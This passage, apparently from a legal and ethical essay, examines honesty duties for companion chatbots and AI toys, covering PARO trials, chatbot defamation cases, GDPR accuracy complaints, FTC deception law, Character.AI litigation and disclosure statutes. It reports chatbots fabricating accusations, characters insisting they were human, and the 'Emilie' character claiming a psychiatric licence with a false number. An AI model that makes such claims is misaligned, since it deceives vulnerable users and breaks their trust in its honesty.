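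Russell Blackford replied in *Robots and Reality* (2012) that people already indulge in much minor sentimentality, and that a commitment to truth can leave room for it. That seems right about a healthy adult who pats a robot dog and knows what it is. His argument is less helpful for someone who can no longer understand what the robot is. But if Damiano and Dumouchel are right that growing fond of such a machine requires no false belief, even that person may get comfort from a robot seal as other people do from a soft blanket.

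Trials support a modest benefit from PARO. Jøranson and colleagues (2015) studied 60 residents of Norwegian nursing homes, some of whom met in groups with PARO twice a week for 12 weeks. Three months after the sessions ended, these residents' agitation and depression had improved compared with those of residents who received ordinary care. Moyle and colleagues (2017) studied 415 residents of 28 care homes in Australia. They gave one group PARO, another the same seal with its robotic features switched off, and a third the usual care. Compared with usual care, PARO improved pleasure and, on video recordings, agitation, though a standard questionnaire showed no difference in agitation. Compared with the switched-off seal, PARO was better only at engaging residents, who looked at it and talked to it more.

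Sparrow predicted that the benefit would depend on delusion, but residents got much of it from a seal that was switched off, which is some evidence against this. It isn't decisive, because a confused resident might mistake a still, furry seal for a sleeping animal. A better test would have staff tell half the residents at every session that PARO is a robot. If both halves benefited equally, the deception would be unnecessary and the question of consent would largely disappear.

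Until then, people in the early stages of dementia can say in advance whether they would want a robot seal even if they came to think it was alive. This is close to the prior agreement Bok asks for. But they may feel differently later, so staff should also take the seal away from anyone who seems frightened or upset by it. When a resident asks "is he real?", a carer can say "he's a robot seal, would you like to hold him?", which lets the resident keep the seal without anyone having to lie.

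This tolerance does not carry over easily to a pet that talks. If a resident asks a robot seal whether she has taken her tablets, it only squeaks, but a talking bear might say "yes", and she is less able than almost anyone to check the answer.

### People who never agreed

A buyer who accepts a less truthful toy during set-up cannot waive other people's interests. If a toy bear tells a child that her grandmother's pills are safe to take, the grandmother may lose her medicine and see her grandchild in hospital. The buyer also cannot consent for a visiting friend who joins in the game, or for the people whom users talk to afterwards. A child who tells the class that spiders have six legs is unlikely to add that she heard it from a toy bear that presents itself as a four-year-old.

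Some toys reach strangers directly, without a user repeating what the toy said. Curio's toy rocket listened to everything near it whenever it was on, and it surprised Murray and colleagues by joining a conversation that wasn't addressed to it. An adult in the next room who hears a small voice answer a question hasn't agreed to a game of pretend and may not know that one is going on.

Novelists also spread mistakes, and nobody thinks they should get consent from everyone their readers will ever meet. Defenders can fairly use this comparison to excuse the error about spiders, because people tolerate some trivial error from one another, and a rule that protected every third party from it would forbid most jokes. The comparison does not excuse the error about the pills, because people who tolerate trivial errors have not accepted a risk of poisoning, and the company could foresee that a toy in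 a family home would talk to people other than its owner.

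## How courts and regulators treat disclaimers on chatbots

A company can show a notice to its chatbot's users, but not to everyone the chatbot mentions. ChatGPT invented an accusation against Mark Walters, an American radio host and gun-rights campaigner, while answering someone else. Walters sued OpenAI and lost, partly because the user had seen the company's warnings.

### The warnings that helped OpenAI

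In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT produced a false summary in which the suit accused Walters of embezzling the foundation's money. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia. In May 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. According to Tedone (2026), it did so for three reasons, each sufficient on its own.

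The first reason concerned what the words conveyed. As the law firm Loeb & Loeb (2025) explains, a statement is defamatory in Georgia only if people could reasonably understand it as describing "actual facts" about the person. The court asked how a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have taken the summary. Another law firm, Quinn Emanuel, lists what such a reader had to go on:

- ChatGPT had warned that it could not open the complaint Riehl had linked to.
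- It had also noted that the lawsuit was more recent than its training data.
- OpenAI's terms and notices said that ChatGPT might produce inaccurate information.
- Riehl had seen ChatGPT make things up before.
- He had the real complaint, and within about ninety minutes he knew that the summary was wrong.

OpenAI's standing notice was only one of five reasons for doubt. The first two were warnings about the particular answer, and in experiments, such warnings have changed people's beliefs much more than standing notices have.

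The second reason was that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault. He argued that it was negligent to release a system known to make things up. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, by the law professor Eric Goldman, quotes the court's reply that this would make a developer liable for every mistake, however careful it had been. The warnings helped OpenAI here too, because the court counted them among the company's efforts to prevent harm. The third reason was that Walters admitted he had suffered no actual damage.

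Walters had anticipated the argument about warnings in a brief quoted in Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*. He compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who begins every story with "I don't know if this is true or not, but", and said that libel law would be very different if a sprinkling of disclaimers were enough to avoid it. That is a good objection to letting a disclaimer alone decide a case, but the court didn't need to do so because Riehl never believed the summary. Goldman thinks the case was so weak that it offers only limited lessons, and a Georgia trial court's ruling does not bind other courts.

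The court's reasoning gives some legal support to the view that an AI presenting itself as a child owes its users less honesty. If a listener's reasons for doubt affect what a statement conveys, "I'm only four" could count as another reason. But the court considered a reader who knew the system's faults and could check its answers. A child who asks a toy bear about spiders doesn't know its faults and can't check what it says, so a court that applied the same test from the child's position could reach the opposite result.

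### Courts that don't expect users to check

German courts have been less persuaded by the argument that everyone knows AI makes mistakes. In September 2025 the regional court in Hamburg considered a post that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, had made from its own account on the social network X. Grok had told a user that Campact, a German campaign group, got a large share of its money from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any federal money, and xAI offered no evidence for the claim.

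LG Hamburg (2025) ordered xAI to stop spreading the claim. The court saw no reason to think that users would stop treating Grok's posts as statements of fact because an AI wrote them. It thought users might even give the posts extra weight, since Grok's own output described its statements as based on facts. The court held xAI responsible for the posts because it had adopted them as its own by presenting them on the account.

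A Munich court addressed more directly the argument that users can check an AI's answers. Google's search engine had displayed AI-written overviews that mixed up two related publishers with other companies and said the publishers were known for dishonest practices such as subscription traps. Google argued that sensible users could follow the links, and knew they had to, because nobody should trust AI blindly. The court replied that a speaker remains liable for a false statement even if readers could have found out the truth by further research (LG München I, 2026). It compared the overviews to newspaper headlines, which many people read without turning to the article, and added that the feature would be much less useful if everybody had to treat it as unreliable and check each link.

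The kind of claim explains some of the difference from the Georgia case. The publishers wanted an order to stop, which German law allows without proof of fault, whereas Walters wanted money. Both German decisions were also interim orders. The Munich court noted that the overview contained no hint that it might be unreliable, so the court did not have to decide what effect a clear warning beside the answer would have had.

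The courts in both countries were protecting the people and organisations that the AI had described. A Canadian tribunal has ruled for a user who relied on a wrong answer, a case closer to that of grandma's pills. Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a ticket and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The chatbot's answer linked to a page with the airline's policy, which did not allow this. In February 2024 British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay him about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. It saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the airline's website was accurate and another was not.

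Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, which requires that the user's reliance on the answer was reasonable. A chatbot's persona could make a large difference to whether it was. It is reasonable to rely on an airline's help service about that airline's fares, but an adult who bought a ticket because of what a cartoon bear said would have a weaker case. The company would find it harder to argue that a four-year-old's reliance was unreasonable, since a child that young may reasonably believe the bear.

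### Accuracy as a duty to the person described

European data protection law goes further. Article 5(1)(d) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase what is wrong, whether or not anybody believes it.

The Austrian privacy group noyb has brought two complaints against OpenAI under this rule. The first, filed in Austria in April 2024, concerns a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date and said that correction was not possible (The Star, *OpenAI's ChatGPT targeted in Austrian privacy complaint*, 2024).

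The second case concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. He has never been accused of any crime, but ChatGPT gave his home town and the number of his sons correctly. noyb's *Complaint* (2025), which the group sent to Norway's data protection authority that March, treats OpenAI's notice that its output may not accurately reflect real people as an admission that the company cannot meet the duty of accuracy. According to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*, the group also argues that a company cannot avoid its legal duties with a disclaimer.

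No regulator has ruled on either complaint. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises many American technology companies in Europe, moved the Austrian one to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025, according to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*. noyb's list of its cases, *Artificial Intelligence*, still showed it as pending in October 2026. The commission has also led on the Norwegian complaint since June 2025, and noyb still listed it as pending in November 2026.

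In May 2024 a task force of the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national regulators together, gave noyb's argument some support. In its preliminary views on ChatGPT, the task force welcomed notices about unreliable output but said they were not enough to satisfy the accuracy principle. This view does not bind courts, and companies have a possible answer, because accuracy under the GDPR depends on the purpose for which a company uses the data. OpenAI offers ChatGPT as a source of information, and another company could argue that its storytelling bear has a different purpose. That argument might not cover a false story about a real neighbour.

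The GDPR's accuracy rule covers only personal data, so it doesn't apply to most of what a toy says. A toy that tells a child spiders have six legs is wrong but doesn't breach the rule. A toy bear might breach it if it remembers what a child says about their grandmother's illness and repeats it wrongly.

### The overall impression and the fine print

In the United States, the main legal test for misleading products comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency. Under its 1983 policy statement, a company deceives people if three conditions hold:

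1. It makes a claim, leaves something out or does something that is likely to mislead.
2. The consumers it is likely to mislead are acting reasonably in the circumstances.
3. The point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they choose or do.

The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. It judges the overall, or "net," impression of the whole advertisement or practice instead of taking each sentence separately. If reasonable people could understand a claim in two ways and one of them is false, the company is responsible for the false one. When a company aims at a particular group, such as children, the agency asks how an ordinary member of that group would understand the claim.

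Fine print can fail this test even when it is true. In *FTC v. Cyberspace.com* (2006), companies posted cheques, usually for $3.50, to homes and businesses. Small print on the back said that cashing the cheque meant agreeing to pay a monthly fee for internet access. A federal appeals court held that the mailing was deceptive because it looked like a refund or rebate. Of the roughly 225,000 customers the companies billed, fewer than 1% had ever used the service, which strongly suggested that they did not know they had bought it.

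The FTC's later guidance on online advertising adds that a disclosure may qualify a claim but cannot fix a false one by contradicting it. For example, "Batteries not included" qualifies a picture of a moving toy. If the bear tells a child "I'm really alive" while the parents' app states that it is a machine, the disclosure contradicts the bear's claim, and the child never sees it.

This test resembles the full-duty view because both depend on what listeners come to believe. It differs in its third condition, which excludes the many false beliefs that do not affect what anyone buys or does. "Spiders have six legs" would probably not be material. A false answer to "does this cost anything?" plainly would be, and "I'll be sad if you go" might be if it keeps a child playing or a parent paying. "I'm only four" is a harder case. No reasonable parent would take it literally on the front of a toy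 box. But if it persuades parents that the toy neither records nor remembers what it hears, it misleads them about something they care about.

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions. The orders included no findings against the companies. The FTC does not appear to have decided a case on whether labeling a chatbot as fiction corrects the impression its character gives.

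### Character.AI and the fiction label

The dispute that came closest to settling this concerns Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters. Its maker, Character Technologies, describes it as a place to write stories and role-play, according to AEI, an American think tank. For some time the company reminded users in each chat that everything the characters said was made up. After the first lawsuit over a user's death, in October 2024, it strengthened this disclaimer, telling users that the chatbot was not a real person, that they should "treat everything it says as fiction" and that they should not rely on it for facts or advice. Characters with names such as "therapist" or "doctor" got an extra notice that they were not licensed professionals.

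This notice is much clearer than "ChatGPT can make mistakes". It appears in the chat itself and covers both what the speaker is and how far to trust what it says. But the characters often told users otherwise.

#### The Garcia ruling

Megan Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to characters based on *Game of Thrones*. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes that everything in the complaint is true and decides only whether it would amount to a legal claim, so the judge made no findings about what happened.

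In an *Order* (2025) signed on 20 May, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the case go ahead, including a claim for deceptive practices under Florida law. Garcia alleged that many characters insisted they were real people when asked, and that others presented themselves as psychologists or therapists. Conway held that Garcia had described deceptive conduct in enough detail. Garcia also alleged that her son believed the characters were real, though not that he thought the therapists were licensed.

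The court let a deception claim proceed against a product that carried a fiction label, but did not discuss the label in its ruling. The defendants mainly objected that the complaint did not show that any deception had harmed Sewell, rather than that a notice had corrected the deception. The court therefore did not decide whether the label was a defence.

In a separate claim, Garcia alleged that the company had failed to warn of the app's dangers. Conway noted that under Florida law such a claim fails if the person never read the product's warning, since a better one would have made no difference. The defendants wanted Garcia to show that she had a habit of reading warnings, but Conway found no authority for requiring this. Small print that parents never read could therefore help a toy company if they complain that it warned them too little. It would not help if they complain that the company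 misled them, because under the FTC's test a notice that nobody reads does nothing to correct a false impression.

The company also argued that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects the characters' words as speech, and compared the characters to computer-controlled ones in video games. Conway was "not prepared" to hold that the words were speech at that stage, because the defendants had not explained why words that a language model strings together are speech. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, including the lack of age checks and characters that said "uhm" and appeared to be typing, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in the chats. If other courts follow her, a plaintiff would do better to attack a toy's childish voice as a design choice than to attack a particular thing it says.

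After the ruling, the company said it looked forward to defending the case and listed its "updated prominent disclaimers" among its safety features, Futurism reported. In January 2026, before a jury had considered those disclaimers, Character Technologies, its founders and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in other states on undisclosed terms. A settlement is not an admission of liability and sets no precedent.

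#### Characters that claim to be doctors

On 8 January 2026 Kentucky's attorney general sued the company and its founders under the state's consumer protection and data protection laws. Kentucky alleges that the company marketed Character.AI as harmless entertainment while knowing that it was dangerous for children. Citing the company's own records, the state says that users in the United States had created more than 21.6 million accounts by March 2025, over 2.1 million of them with a stated age below 18. If the FTC's approach applies, the more children the company knew it had as users, the more a court should consider how a child would understand the fiction label.

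On 1 May 2026, Pennsylvania's Department of State and medical board sued over "Emilie", a character that a user had created and described as a doctor of psychiatry. According to the law firm Dechert's summary of the complaint, Emilie told an investigator that it had attended medical school and practised for seven years, and offered to carry out a psychiatric assessment. When asked about a Pennsylvania licence, it said it had one and gave a false number. Cooley (2026) reports that users had interacted with the character about 45,500 times by mid-April.

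Duane Morris' *No AI Law, No Problem* points out that the suit relies on the state's decades-old Medical Practice Act rather than any AI law. According to WHYY's *Pennsylvania sues AI company*, the suit asks the court to order the company to stop its chatbots from practising medicine unlawfully. The company has long said that its characters are fictional and that each chat carries a prominent notice saying so. The disclaimer may be a weaker defence here than in a deception claim, because the state objects to a character that presents itself as licensed, whether or not anybody is fooled. The investigator presumably knew that Emilie was a chatbot. No court appears to have ruled on the point yet.

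A persona with limited competence has a legal advantage. A chatbot that plays a four-year-old bear claims no qualifications, so it is hard to accuse it of posing as a doctor. That advantage would shrink if the bear said that its mother, a vet, had taught it all about medicine.

#### The bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy protection in Delaware on 12 October 2026. The company blamed high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", in court papers quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Filing for bankruptcy generally pauses private lawsuits against a company. Governments can still enforce consumer protection law, but they cannot simply collect money ahead of other creditors.

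Two days later a coalition of states told the bankruptcy court that any sale would have to address their concerns. The Oregon Department of Justice's *Attorney General Rayfield Takes Action to Protect Kids and Consumers* (2026) describes the range of characters on the app, from celebrities and children's cartoon characters to self-described psychologists and doctors. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), the states' notice says that their investigations found possible violations, including chatbots posing as licensed professionals and false statements about safety, and that talks with the company ended without agreement. Kentucky's attorney general was still the only one to have sued.

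The states want any buyer to remove characters that present themselves as therapists, doctors or lawyers, and to stop misleading people about whether characters are human. They do not ask for a better label on the doctor characters, which suggests that they do not think a notice can fix that sort of claim, though their demand is a negotiating position and not a ruling. They make no similar demand about the cartoon characters, where their concern is who uses them and what the conversations cover.

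In 2025 the company barred users under 18 from open-ended chats. The states object that the restriction depends on identifying minors correctly and that a buyer could lift it because it is voluntary. By November, 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the planned sale of users' data (Giella, 2026, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). The private cases have been settled and the company is in bankruptcy, so a court now looks unlikely to rule on its fiction label soon unless Kentucky or Pennsylvania pursues its case to judgment.

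### What companion chatbots must disclose

Lawmakers have not waited for the courts. Several places now require certain chatbots to tell users what they are.

| Law | Applies from | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| New York's AI companion law | 5 November 2025 | A notice that the user is not communicating with a human, at the start (at most once a day) and at least every three hours in a continuing conversation |
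| California's SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | A clear notice that the chatbot is artificial, if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human; extra duties for known minors |
| Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act | 2 August 2026 | Systems that tell people, by the first interaction at the latest, that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious |

SB 243 covers chatbots that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. A talking bear that remembers its owner would probably qualify. The law exempts simple voice assistants, but only if they neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke emotional responses. It also exempts video game characters that can talk only about the game and cannot discuss subjects such as self-harm.

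In California, a company that sells a plush bear with a chatbot would owe adults no general notice that it is AI, because hardly any adult would mistake the bear for a human. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must tell them that they are talking to AI. After every three hours of continuous use, it must also remind the child that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. A company that sells a toy for four-year-olds could hardly claim not to know that its users are minors. Few small children talk to a toy for three hours without stopping, however, so the first notice matters more than the reminders. The law also requires measures against sexual content for minors and a published procedure for users who mention suicide. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

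The EU rule depends on whether the use of AI is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", a standard most five-year-olds would not meet. According to the Act's introduction, companies should take account of people who are vulnerable because of age or disability if the system is intended for them. A maker of children's toys would therefore be unwise to rely on what is obvious to parents. Another part of the Act, in force since February 2025, prohibits systems, however they are labelled, that exploit age-related vulnerabilities in ways that distort behaviour and are reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

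China's internet regulator published draft rules for human-like AI services in December 2025. Providers would have to tell users prominently that they are dealing with AI, remind them when they show signs of depending on it too much, and suggest a break after two hours of continuous use. Providers would also need a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to minors, and could not imitate the relatives of elderly users. The final measures appear to have taken effect on 15 July 2026, with much the same structure and a ban on virtual relatives and partners for minors.

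None of these laws has a separate rule for a persona that presents itself as a child or a pet. The Chinese rules come closest to regulating the character, but they cover the relationship it claims to have with the user, not how much it claims to know. A bear character that called itself a child's little brother might count as a virtual relative, but one that was simply a bear would not. In January 2026, Steve Padilla, the California state senator who wrote SB 243, proposed halting sales of toys with companion chatbots for four years. His bill also depends on the product and its users, so it would treat a toy that talks like a child the same as one that talks like a professor.

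These laws also barely regulate whether a chatbot's statements are true. A bear that announces it is a computer and not a person has met its duty to disclose, even if it also says that spiders have six legs. The notices help with the question "are you alive?", since a child who understands that the bear is a computer has part of the answer. But a law that requires the words "not human" doesn't forbid a bear to say that it is alive, because real bears are alive and aren't human.

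### What the toy bear's company could rely on

A company whose chatbot gives the wrong number of legs for a spider is fairly safe from liability, but the fiction label has little to do with it. The error defames nobody, is not personal data and rarely causes a loss. Most small falsehoods carry no legal liability, so its absence doesn't show that the company has been honest.

A bear that says "I'm alive" carries more legal risk, because Garcia's claim about characters that insisted they were real survived a motion to dismiss, and a notice addressed to parents would be a weak defense when a child believed the bear. But the plaintiff would have to show that the child was misled in a way that caused some loss, which would be hard for an adult buyer who knew about the game. A label is likely to help most when the person complaining saw and understood it and the bear never told them otherwise.

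The company's best defence over the pills comes from old cases about books. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people picked and ate wild mushrooms after consulting an encyclopedia of mushrooms, and both needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the publisher was not liable, because the ideas in a book are not a product and a publisher has no duty to check an author's facts. The company might argue that its toy bear also produces only words.

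The comparison is not very close, because Putnam's had not written the encyclopedia, whereas a toy company chooses the model, writes the hidden instructions and can test what the bear says about medicine before selling it. The bear fits better with Conway's reasoning that a company has a duty to take precautions against a foreseeable risk it creates and can control. A notice would count as one precaution, but a court would probably ask why the company didn't also make the bear refuse to answer. If the company had told the model to get things wrong for fun, that instruction would make the label true but would also be evidence against the company.

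Courts have not yet decided whether the disclaimer "treat everything it says as fiction" defeats a claim by someone who believed the character anyway. They also do not appear to have considered whether a persona's claim to know little counts as a warning, or whether that claim could be deceptive when the system behind it is capable. A deception case would need an unusual plaintiff, someone harmed because nobody took a toy's correct warning seriously when it came in a baby's voice.
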